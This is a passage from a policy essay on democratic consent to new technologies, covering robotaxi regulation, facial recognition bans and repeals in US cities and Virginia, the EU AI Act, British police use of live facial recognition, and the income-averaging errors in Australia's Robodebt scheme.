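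Local refusals may still lead to deaths or injuries. The insurers' study implied about four police-reportable crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.3 for Waymo. If Waymo drove 10 million miles a year in a city and each mile replaced one driven by a person, the city would have about 27 fewer such crashes a year. If half of Waymo's miles were driven empty and replaced no human driving, it would have about seven fewer. Minneapolis has much harsher winters than any city for which the study reported separate results, so its council had good reason to be less sure of the benefit.

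The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told Congress that the SELF DRIVE Act would eliminate accountability to state and local governments. This matters for consent because residents can attend a council meeting and vote out a councillor over a single local service. A member of Congress represents far more people and votes on far more subjects, so few voters are likely to base their vote on robotaxis.

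Moving a decision from cities to a state legislature or Congress does not always remove public consent, since those lawmakers are elected too. A legislature that debated robotaxis and voted to allow them would have consented on its constituents' behalf, even if some cities disagreed. Consent is most clearly lost when the higher government stops cities from deciding but makes no decision itself, or leaves the decision to an appointed body such as the CPUC.

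Congress could avoid much of this conflict by setting uniform vehicle standards and letting each city decide whether to admit a robotaxi service. Some cities might still keep companies out, but companies could use the same car design in all the others. The main danger is that a well-organised group of drivers could persuade a council to exclude a service that most residents wanted. A direct vote of residents, which San Diego's transport board requested, would reduce that danger because the drivers would have to persuade their own passengers.

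## Facial recognition bans: how they were won, narrowed and repealed

San Diego's council could only ask the state for a say over robotaxis. But American cities run their own police departments, so their councils can decide what equipment officers use. Between 2019 and 2021, more than a dozen cities used that power to ban facial recognition.

### Why cities banned it

San Francisco passed the first of these bans. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the decision to a 2014 case about Denise Green, a driver whom police had wrongly stopped because of a licence-plate reader's error. The city re-examined its surveillance policy, and on 14 May 2019 its Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 for a ban. According to WNYC's *San Francisco Approves Ban On Government's Use Of Facial Recognition Technology*, the same ordinance required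 departments to disclose their other surveillance technologies and get the board's approval for how they used them.

Campaigners such as the digital rights group EFF argued that facial recognition was especially likely to misidentify women and people of colour, and that even an accurate version could let the authorities track people in real time. There was good evidence for the first claim. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, found that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. More accurate software can answer the first objection, but it makes the tracking problem worse.

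In May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the country. Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban on 24 June. The same day, news broke that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. Portland, Oregon, passed its ban in September, New Orleans in December and Minneapolis the following February. In Portland, Maine, voters refused consent directly by approving a ban in a November 2020 ballot.

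The New Orleans council was reacting to police secrecy as well as to the risk of bias. The city's police had admitted that they hid their use of facial recognition from the council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group.

In a 2019 Pew survey, 56% of American adults trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, so the bans did not reflect a national majority against the technology. Residents of these cities may well have been more sceptical, but the theory of salience explains the bans better than the polls do. Civil liberties groups had a proposal ready, the protests made police conduct the main political subject of the summer, and few voters cared enough about keeping the software to punish a councillor for banning it.

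### What the bans covered

A typical ban applied to the city's own agencies. San Francisco's ban covered all 53 city departments but exempted the airport and the port, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*. It did not apply to businesses, private individuals or federal agencies. Unusually, Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using facial recognition in places open to the public.

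A city also has no authority over the state police or county sheriffs who work on the same streets. Some police forces kept getting facial recognition results after a ban.

Lists of bans from the period make the movement look larger than it was. Campus Safety's *Virginia Lawmakers Ban Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2021) counts California, New Hampshire and Oregon among the states that had banned the technology, but their laws restricted its use with police body cameras and did not cover ordinary searches of photographs. California's 2019 law also had a three-year limit, and it lapsed at the start of 2023 after a bill to make it permanent failed in 2022.

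Other bans gained exemptions. Vermont banned police from using facial recognition statewide in October 2020, then found that it had also outlawed software for analysing seized evidence of child sexual abuse. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) says legislators exempted this software in 2021. The association, which represents companies that sell the technology, cites Vermont as a warning against blanket bans, though a narrow amendment was enough to correct the state's mistake.

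| Place | Original decision | Later change | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Ban, 2019 (8–1) | Voters loosened the ordinance's approval rules in 2024 | Ban in force |
| Boston | Ban, 2020 (unanimous) | None of note | Ban in force |
| Portland, Oregon | Ban, 2020, including many businesses | None of note | Ban in force |
| Minneapolis | Ban, 2021 | None of note | Ban in force |
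| California | Three-year limit on use with body cameras, 2019 | Not renewed | Lapsed in 2023 |
| New Orleans | Ban, 2020 (6–0) | Council allowed some uses in 2022 (4–2) | Ban partly reversed |
| Virginia | Ban on local police, 2021 (unanimous) | Legislature allowed 14 uses in 2022 | Ban back in force |

### The companies' pauses

Three large technology companies also announced limits on their facial recognition businesses in June 2020, within four days of one another. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a law governing it.

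Congress passed no such law. Amazon extended its pause in 2021 "until further notice", and in 2024 Microsoft barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. In 2023 IBM won a contract to build a biometric system for Britain's Home Office. The company said the contract was consistent with its 2020 statement because the system was not for mass surveillance.

These decisions had little effect on the police, because most police forces bought from specialist suppliers. Virginia's state police, for example, used software from DataWorks Plus. Each company also decided for itself what it had promised and could change its mind without anyone's approval, so the pauses were not a form of oversight.

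### Virginia's repeal, and the ban's return

Virginia's legislature passed its ban unanimously in early 2021. Security Magazine's *Virginia's bill to ban facial recognition technology* explains that, until then, police could use facial recognition without the knowledge of local or state leaders. The ban stopped local and campus police from buying or using it unless a statute expressly authorised them to, which in effect required consent from elected representatives. The head of the state's sheriffs' association complained that earlier drafts would have left the choice to each locality, with public input.

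The ban took effect that July, and within months legislators were working on its replacement. Supporters of replacing it pointed to recent murders in northern Virginia, including those attributed to a man newspapers called the "shopping cart killer". A retired police major testified that officers there had used the technology in thousands of cases without a misidentification. Democrats and Republicans worked together on the new law, according to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*.

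The votes were much closer than in 2021. LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022) records that the House of Delegates first defeated the bill, 53 to 46, on 3 March 2022. The House agreed to reconsider it the same day and passed an amended version 54 to 42 six days later. The Senate accepted the amended version 27 to 13. In April the House tied 49 to 49 on the governor's proposed changes, then voted again and accepted them 50 to 46.

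The new law allowed 14 uses, such as identifying a suspect, a victim or a missing person, and forbade police to track an identified person in public in real time. Officers could not cite a match in a warrant application, so they needed other evidence. Departments had to publish annual reports. The law also covered the state police, whom the ban had left out. One of its sponsors asked colleagues whether they wanted the state force to use facial recognition "with guardrails or not."

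The software had to achieve at least 98% "true positives" in a NIST test and perform about equally well across demographic groups. A true positive rate measures how often a system finds the right person when that person's photograph is in the database, not how often it suggests a stranger when the photograph is missing. The second kind of error can turn an innocent person into a suspect, so the ban on using matches in warrant applications probably protected people from wrongful arrest better than the accuracy standard did.

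Hardly any police force took up the new power. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) found that no local or campus force had reported using facial recognition in 2023 or 2024. The department then surveyed 199 forces and received 154 usable replies. Three forces said they had used it. Two of them had withheld their data to protect investigations, and the third had not known it had to report. Most of the others said they lacked money or staff, had never considered the technology or did not think they needed it.

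Of the 154 departments, 151 did not use the technology in 2023 or 2024, when the law allowed it, which makes the urgency claimed in 2022 hard to believe. The figures depend on what police chose to disclose, though, and some departments said the paperwork had deterred them, so a looser law might have led to more use.

The 2022 law also had an expiry date, 1 July 2026. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) includes it among expiring laws and lists no replacement. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that the 2021 wording for campus police took effect again that day, and the code lists the same change for local police. Virginia's ban, often cited as an example of repeal, is therefore back in force, although no legislator voted in 2026 to restore it. Police in Bristol, one of the few cities where they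 had adopted the technology under the 2022 law, now need a new statute to keep using it.

The restored ban again omits the state police, and the rules written for them in 2022 have expired too. According to Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026), the force stopped using its system in March 2024. If it resumed, it would face fewer restrictions than before the ban returned.

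### New Orleans

A rise in killings, to numbers New Orleans had last seen in the years after Hurricane Katrina, led Mayor LaToya Cantrell to push the city council to relax the ban. The council did so in July 2022 by four votes to two. KVIA, a television station, notes that six of the seven members had voted for the original ordinance, with one absent. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Louisiana objected that there was "absolutely no evidence" that bringing the technology back would reduce violence.

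The replacement was still fairly strict. Police could use facial recognition only to investigate 39 listed violent crimes and had to get a judge's approval first, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). EPIC's *Project Dystopia* describes their later use of live facial recognition as a clear violation of the 2022 rule, and reports that the council responded by considering an ordinance to permit it. If passed, the ordinance would have authorised, after the fact, a practice that elected representatives had first banned and then allowed only in a much narrower form.

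### Europe's prohibition and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act applies to every police force in its member countries but forbids far less than the American bans. It bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition, in publicly accessible spaces. It regulates systems that police use to search recorded footage as high-risk but does not ban them.

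Even the prohibition on real-time use has exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, but in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

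The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained these exceptions, but in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove them and ban real-time identification entirely. National governments wanted more freedom for their police. In three days of negotiations that December, Parliament gave up the complete ban in return for tighter conditions on the exceptions and bans on other practices, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work.

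The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. A country that wants to use the exceptions must first pass its own law allowing them. This requirement protects consent better than most American bans do, but only as long as the country's legislature respects the Act's limits. Britain, which is outside the EU, began using facial recognition without first passing such a law.

Hungary tested those limits within weeks. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law to prevent Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending is a far less serious offence than the Act's exceptions require. The Act bans only real-time use, so whether such use broke the prohibition depends partly on how quickly the police identified people, though marchers could be fined either way.

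### What a city cannot reach

Since 2025, officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people they stop and compare their faces with government records. People cannot decline a scan, according to an internal document that the news site 404 Media obtained in 2025. The government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of American citizens. Federal agents used facial recognition in Minneapolis during a large immigration operation in early 2026, although the city had banned its own police from using it in 2021.

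Extending a city's facial recognition ban to federal officers would probably fail in court. Law360's *Feds Win Bid To Pause Philly's ICE Agent Unmasking, ID Law* reports that a judge paused a Philadelphia law requiring federal agents to uncover their faces and display badges, because it probably interfered unconstitutionally with federal operations. A ban on the agents' use of facial recognition would be open to the same objection.

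Cities can still control their own officers, and that may soon matter more. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) describes a plan to give ICE's facial recognition tool to thousands of local police. A ban on city use should apply no matter who supplies the software. But local officers who enforce immigration law under an agreement with ICE act partly under federal authority, so a court might have to decide which rules they follow.

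A scan can also have effects far from the street where it happened. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, uses court records from Maine to show how information ICE holds about a person can reach the officials who screen travellers at the border. Kimery discusses ICE's records in general, not only face scans, but a council has no say over either.

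Congress could restrict federal agencies but has not. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 five Democratic members reintroduced a bill that would stop those agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make some grants to states depend on matching bans. Members first proposed a version in 2020.

### Lasting consent or a peak of attention

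The timing of the bans fits Downs's attention cycle, in which alarm produces a burst of restrictions before interest fades. Reuters was already describing a retreat in May 2022. Its story, published in The Star as *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022), cited rising crime and increased lobbying by developers.

The retreat was limited. San Francisco, Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, kept their bans, and *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, from the Ban the Scan campaign, still cites all four as models. Crime alone cannot explain the reversals elsewhere, because Portland had a record number of killings in 2021 and Minneapolis came close to its own record. New Orleans also had a mayor who campaigned for the change. In Virginia, several legislators said they had always seen the ban as temporary while they studied the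 technology, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022).

The surviving bans do not prove that residents still want them, because a council can keep a ban by doing nothing, just as a state can let robotaxis in by not passing a law. Virginia's ban also returned through inaction. The industry association cites an October 2021 poll in which 75% of Virginians considered police use of facial recognition appropriate and beneficial, only months after their representatives had unanimously banned it. The association has an interest in publicising that figure, but British surveys found similar support. Without a comparable Virginia poll from before the ban, nobody can say whether opinion had shifted, as Wlezien's thermostat would predict, or had favoured police use all along.

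San Francisco's ordinance originally required police to get the board's approval before using new surveillance technologies. In March 2024, the city's voters relaxed that requirement by approving Proposition E, which let police try out such technologies for up to a year before submitting a policy to the board.

Attention has since returned, for different reasons. Immigration enforcement has revived the issue in New York, according to Guerrero (2026) in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*. A city bill would stop businesses scanning their customers' faces, a use that most of the earlier bans did not cover. By August the bill had the support of the mayor's administration and a majority of the council, according to Lane (2026) in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*. McWhinney (2026) reports in *San Diego City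 Council Cans Surveillance Cams* that San Diego's council voted in November to end a surveillance camera programme. Downs's theory allows for a second wave of attention, but the pattern can no longer be described as a single burst in 2020.

The bans left the most oversight in places where councils also gave themselves a way to find out what police were using. San Francisco's disclosure rule has survived in a weaker form since attention peaked, and WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations* reports that the small Illinois city took the same approach in August 2026. Virginia lost its annual reports on facial recognition when the 2022 law expired, but a separate 2024 law, described in MultiState's *AI Policy Overview*, requires every locality to give the state a list of its police surveillance technologies. New Orleans relied on a judge's approval, which protects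 people only if police ask for it.

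## Deployment first, law afterwards: live facial recognition in Britain

American councils could ban facial recognition because they run their own police departments. British police started using live facial recognition without asking any elected body for permission. They relied on common-law powers, developed by judges, to take reasonable steps to prevent and detect crime. Parliament passed its laws on DNA, fingerprints and police photographs before computers could match faces quickly.

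The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) shows how hard the rules are to find. To understand why police may scan faces on their high street, Croydon residents would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and local policies and impact assessments.

### From trials to routine use

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) first used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, according to Computer Weekly's *Driving licence data could be used for police facial recognition*. South Wales Police tried it at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where 2,297 of the system's 2,470 alerts were wrong. Researchers from the University of Essex later studied six of the Met's trials and could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct.

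In July 2019, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a moratorium on live facial recognition. The Met began using it operationally six months later. Computer Weekly lists others who have asked for a new legal framework, including a House of Lords committee, two former biometrics commissioners and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Yet MPs did not openly debate police use of the technology until eight years after it was first deployed. Collingridge's dilemma explains this delay poorly, because critics had pointed out the missing law while few forces were using the cameras.

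The procedure has changed little since the trials. The software deletes the image of anyone who does not match the watchlist. If it finds a possible match, an officer decides whether to stop the person. Ten forces in England and Wales had used live facial recognition by December 2025, and 13 were using it by March 2026. Two forces had also given officers a phone app that compares the face of someone they meet with photographs of people previously arrested.

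### What the Court of Appeal decided in 2020

South Wales Police used the cameras near Ed Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, while he was shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. With help from lawyers at the civil liberties group Liberty, he brought the world's first legal challenge to police use of live facial recognition. He lost in the High Court, which held that the common law gave police enough power to use the technology. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three of his five grounds.

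The judges' most important finding was that South Wales Police had left its officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Police may interfere with a person's private life only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The force had also produced a defective data protection assessment and had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not release the force from its duty to check.

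Bridges lost on proportionality, the question of whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The judges considered the effect on him negligible and reasoned that a very small effect does not become weightier because other people experience it too. A court that reasons this way will struggle to object to scanning three million people if each scan is trivial. But a resident deciding whether to consent to the cameras might care almost entirely about how many people they scan.

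The court did not ban live facial recognition or require an Act of Parliament. Police could correct the main fault by writing better policies, and in 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published national guidance. A superintendent or more senior officer must normally authorise each deployment in writing, though an inspector can do so in an emergency. The ruling therefore led to clearer rules, but police wrote them and decide when they are met.

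### What the cameras find

The Home Office credits live facial recognition with 962 arrests by the Met between September 2024 and September 2025. The force's annual report for that period gives 3,147,436 faces scanned, 2,077 alerts and 10 false alerts. The arrest rate was therefore

962 ÷ 3,147,436 × 100,000 ≈ 31 arrests per 100,000 faces

or one arrest for roughly every 3,300 faces. The fixed cameras in Croydon had a similar rate. They led to 173 arrests in six months, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), and scanned almost half a million faces, which makes about 35 arrests per 100,000.

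The Met's false alerts amounted to about one in 315,000 faces, or one in 208 alerts. The first figure describes the risk to a passer-by, and the second is more relevant to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert. Neither figure includes people on the watchlist whom the system missed.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that depends on who walked past the cameras. If half of the passers-by were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about once in 18 times. If 30% were Black, it would happen about once in 600 times. The watchlist could also explain the imbalance. If Black people are overrepresented on it, Black passers-by are more likely to resemble someone listed, even when the software works equally well for everyone.

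Almost all of the alerts were correct, but fewer than half led to an arrest, partly because watchlists include people who are not wanted for anything. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or rules on keeping police informed of their details.

The number of arrests does not show how many of these people police would have found anyway, or how many were later convicted. The Home Office also cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area from the previous year. Without a comparison to a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) report that knife crime was down and homicides were at their lowest in almost 50 years, so some of the fall might have happened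 without the cameras.

### Consulting and expanding at the same time

When the Home Office opened its consultation on 4 December 2025, it maintained that police already had a legal basis for using facial recognition. But it admitted that the existing framework did not consistently "give the public the confidence that it will be used responsibly". It also wanted police to use the technology "at significantly greater scale", and said they lacked the confidence to do so.

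| When | Steps towards a law | Growth in use |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The consultation opens | Ten forces have used live cameras |
| January 2026 | The consultation is still open | The Home Office announces 40 more vans |
| February to March 2026 | The consultation closes | 13 forces use live cameras |
| April 2026 | The High Court upholds the Met's policy | The Met's scans since January reach 1.7 million |
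| May 2026 | The King's Speech promises a law | The Met uses the cameras in a protest operation |
| November 2026 | The Home Office publishes its plans | The Home Office considers using the cameras for immigration enforcement |

None of the consultation's 17 questions asked whether police should scan crowds at all. The Home Office asked which technologies and organisations a law should cover, how to judge the seriousness of a crime, who should authorise the more intrusive uses and what powers a new overseer should have. These were useful questions, but people who wanted police to stop using the cameras could say so only in their written answers.

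The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced the wider police reforms on 26 January, 17 days before the consultation closed (Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026)). They included the increase to 50 vans. The Met was also scanning more faces, with an average of about 425,000 a month in the first four months of 2026, some 60% above the monthly average for the year to September 2025.

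The Home Office had promised to publish its response within 12 weeks of the closing date, by 7 May, but published it on 4 November. In between, the government used the King's Speech of 13 May, which sets out its plans for new laws, to promise a Police Reform Bill containing a framework for facial recognition. Ministers therefore committed to a law before telling the public what people had said about it.

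According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the consultation received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, and the Home Office did not treat them as representative of public opinion. That was sensible, since people with strong views are the most likely to reply. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also drew on a representative survey of 3,920 adults and discussions with under-represented groups. The department published the survey in December 2025, so ministers had the results when they announced the extra vans, but they did not wait for the consultation to close.

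Liberty (2026) welcomed the promise of a law but argued that safeguards should have been in place before cameras reached town centres and high streets. Use may soon spread further. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reported on 5 November that the Home Office was considering live facial recognition at transport hubs and public events for immigration enforcement.

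Ministers had not introduced the Police Reform Bill by 17 November. The plan had survived a change of prime minister that summer, but a bill that does not finish its stages before the parliamentary session ends normally falls unless MPs agree to carry it over. Sessions usually last about a year, and this one began in May (Ghazi, 2026, *What is Before Parliament?*). On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee launched an inquiry that will examine, among other things, what governance police technology needs to maintain public confidence (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee is taking evidence until 3 February.

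### The High Court's 2026 ruling

Police in central London stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after the Met's live facial recognition system mistook him for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Thompson refused to give his fingerprints, and officers threatened to arrest him. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy on the technology.

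The claimants argued that the Met's policy left officers too much discretion, which was also the main fault in Bridges. They did not argue that the technology was inherently unlawful or that police lacked the power to use it, according to *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS. On 21 April 2026 the judges rejected the claimants' argument, finding that the September 2024 policy sufficiently limited when, where and against whom officers could use the cameras, and that it complied with the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly (Local Government Lawyer, 2026).

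The two rulings are consistent, because South Wales Police had vague rules in 2017 and the Met had more precise ones in 2024. But Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The judges decided whether the policy was clear and lawful, but nobody had asked them the political question of whether Londoners should have these cameras.

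### What the overseers could do

The Home Office names five bodies that share responsibility for overseeing police use of facial recognition: the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the Information Commissioner, the police inspectorate, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the police complaints body. A force does not need permission from any of them before it scans a crowd.

The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner can advise and report, but cannot order a police force to switch off its cameras. The post was empty for most of a year before William Webster took it in 2025. His *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (Webster, 2026) called for a "meaningful regulatory regime". In November 2026, his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026) supported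 the government's plans but warned that the technology was spreading rapidly and that the forces he had observed used it in different ways. He listed seven unanswered questions, including which safeguards would be in the Act itself and whether the new overseer would have enough money.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has stronger powers. It can issue enforcement notices and fines, but only for breaches of data protection law. *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports police use of facial recognition if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent.

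The ICO also depends on police and ministers to tell it about problems. In December 2025, it complained that, despite regular contact, they had not told it about racial bias in the algorithm police use to search recorded images, which is separate from those in the live cameras. Tests had found that, at some settings, the algorithm wrongly suggested Black and Asian people far more often than white people. The ICO can do little to limit the harm from a fault when it learns of it so late. The Home Office says a replacement will be available to forces from 2027.

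The EHRC considered the Met's policy unlawful and intervened in Thompson and Carlo's case, but the judges upheld the policy. Essex Police, one of the heaviest users of live cameras, paused its system after a study of bias. The pause is weak evidence that outside oversight works, because the force could also decide for itself when to restart the cameras.

The government plans to combine the work of several existing overseers in one new body. It would monitor compliance and advise on standards, and could ask a court for an injunction to stop a police force using the technology. This would give Britain a clearer way to stop unlawful use, but the Home Office reserves injunctions for "extreme cases". The new body would also have to persuade a judge before a force had to stop, whereas California's DMV could suspend Cruise first and hear its objections later.

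### Catching up or approving what exists

In one reading of this history, the law is catching up with a new technology. Police ran trials, judges found faults, police corrected them, and ministers are now asking Parliament for permanent rules. In another, the promised law will approve, after the fact, a system that police and ministers had already decided to keep.

A law passed after a practice is established can still correct it. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not indefinitely keep the DNA of people it had never convicted. Parliament responded with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, and the authorities destroyed more than 1.7 million DNA profiles, years after police had collected the samples.

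So far, the process looks like authorisation after the fact. The Home Office bought facial recognition vans before it had finished consulting, did not ask whether the cameras should stay, and described a law partly as a way to use them more. Public support for facial recognition may explain why ministers felt safe doing this.

The contents of the bill could still support the other reading. The government has promised independent tests for bias, a statutory code of practice and a rule that police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate". It says police would use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in an area. That may be a weak limit in London, where an officer could believe that about almost any busy street. But if applied strictly, the limit might rule out the carnival operation that the Home Office praises in the same announcement, because police did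 not arrest most of the sex offenders they stopped there.

| Part of the law | Would suggest the law is catching up | Would suggest later authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A judge or independent body approves each deployment | Senior police officers continue to approve their own |
| Purpose | A list of serious crimes and urgent searches | Any use police consider proportionate |
| Watchlists | Strict limits on who can be included | Categories that match current practice |
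| Enforcement | The overseer can suspend a force's use at once | The overseer must go to court, and only in extreme cases |
| Location of the rules | Main limits in the Act | Main limits in a code that ministers can revise more easily |
| Duration | Powers expire unless Parliament renews them | Powers are permanent |

Big Brother Watch's *Civil Liberties Risks to Watch For in the King's Speech* (2026) calls for a law that reserves police use of live facial recognition for the most serious cases, much as the EU's AI Act does. Police may need to find a missing child within hours. That is a reasonable argument against requiring a judge's approval every time, but it does not justify leaving every decision to the police, because the EU's exception for emergencies already deals with such cases.

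If MPs pass the bill, their vote will count as consent through an elected body, but it may be hard to tell what they have agreed to. According to the UK Government, the same bill would create a national police service, lead to fewer and larger forces, and abolish the elected police and crime commissioners who oversee most local forces. An MP who wants those reforms but opposes the cameras would have to accept or reject both. A separate vote on an amendment, such as one requiring independent approval of each deployment, would give much better evidence of whether Parliament had consented to the cameras or simply left them in place.

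## Withdrawal after harm: automated welfare systems

After losing the Bridges case, British police wrote clearer rules and kept their cameras. Clearer internal rules could not have saved Australia's Robodebt scheme, because its central calculation contradicted the law on benefits. The scheme still ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) recorded that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

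### How averaging invents a debt

Under Australian law, many benefits are calculated fortnight by fortnight. A person who earns nothing in one fortnight can receive the full payment for it, even if they earned a good wage earlier in the year. Claimants reported their earnings for each fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service.

The tax office held different information. Employers told it how much they had paid each worker and over what period, but they did not have to state the period more precisely than the financial year, which runs from July to June. Robodebt spread the total evenly over whatever period the employer had given:

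assumed fortnightly income = total pay ÷ days in the period × 14

If the claimant did not explain the difference between the two sets of figures, the department recalculated their benefits using the assumed income instead of the income they had reported.

Suppose a woman works full-time from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000. She then leaves her job to study, earns nothing, and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, claimants can earn A$400 a fortnight before losing any benefit, and then lose 50 cents for each extra dollar. Her employer reports her pay as covering the whole financial year, so the formula treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight.

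| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$300 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$200 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$3,900 |

A 10% penalty would bring the demand to A$4,290, although she reported her income correctly and owed nothing. Averaging also understates her income for the months when she worked, but she claimed no benefits then, so that error does not reduce the alleged debt.

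Deanna Amato's debt arose in much the same way. She worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then became a student and received A$2,882 in student benefits for five fortnights in 2012. According to her lawyer's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019), the department demanded A$3,215 in March 2018, including a penalty. That was more than it had ever paid her, partly because it had counted a sixth fortnight in which it paid her nothing.

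The department sent its letters to an address she had left about three years earlier, and kept writing there after the post office returned one. In September 2018 it took her entire tax refund of A$1,710. She learned of the debt the following January. The department used its legal powers to get her pay records from her employer only after she sued. The records showed that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight but underpaid her by A$485 overall.

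Averaging works reliably only for people with steady pay, which few claimants had. Peter Whiteford analysed benefit records for the royal commission into Robodebt and described the results in an Austaxpolicy article. Among claimants with earnings, income was stable over the financial year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of unemployed people and students, and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings in income.

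Before Robodebt, officials used averaging only in limited circumstances and often with the claimant's agreement. According to the royal commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff had previously chosen about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, checked each file and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and it left claimants to disprove the debts.

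Many people could not produce payslips, because the debts went back about five years and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Others never learned that they had to produce them. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department, yet by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week. By the end of January 2017, it had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

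### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

Collingridge's dilemma cannot excuse Robodebt, because government lawyers identified the main fault before the scheme began. The commission's findings show how officials and ministers responded to that warning and later ones.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubt that averaging fits the law | The proposal to Cabinet leaves out averaging and states that no new law is needed |
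| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports and the national council of welfare charities describe false debts and their effects | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks whether averaging is legal | The department supplies a new legal opinion that cites no statute or case |
| 2017 onwards | Tribunal members overturn debts that rest on averaging alone | The agency corrects those cases and carries on |
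| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concludes that averaging is not permissible | The department never has the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors find no legal basis for one claimant's debt | The agency cancels her debt and seeks the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government ends the practice in November |

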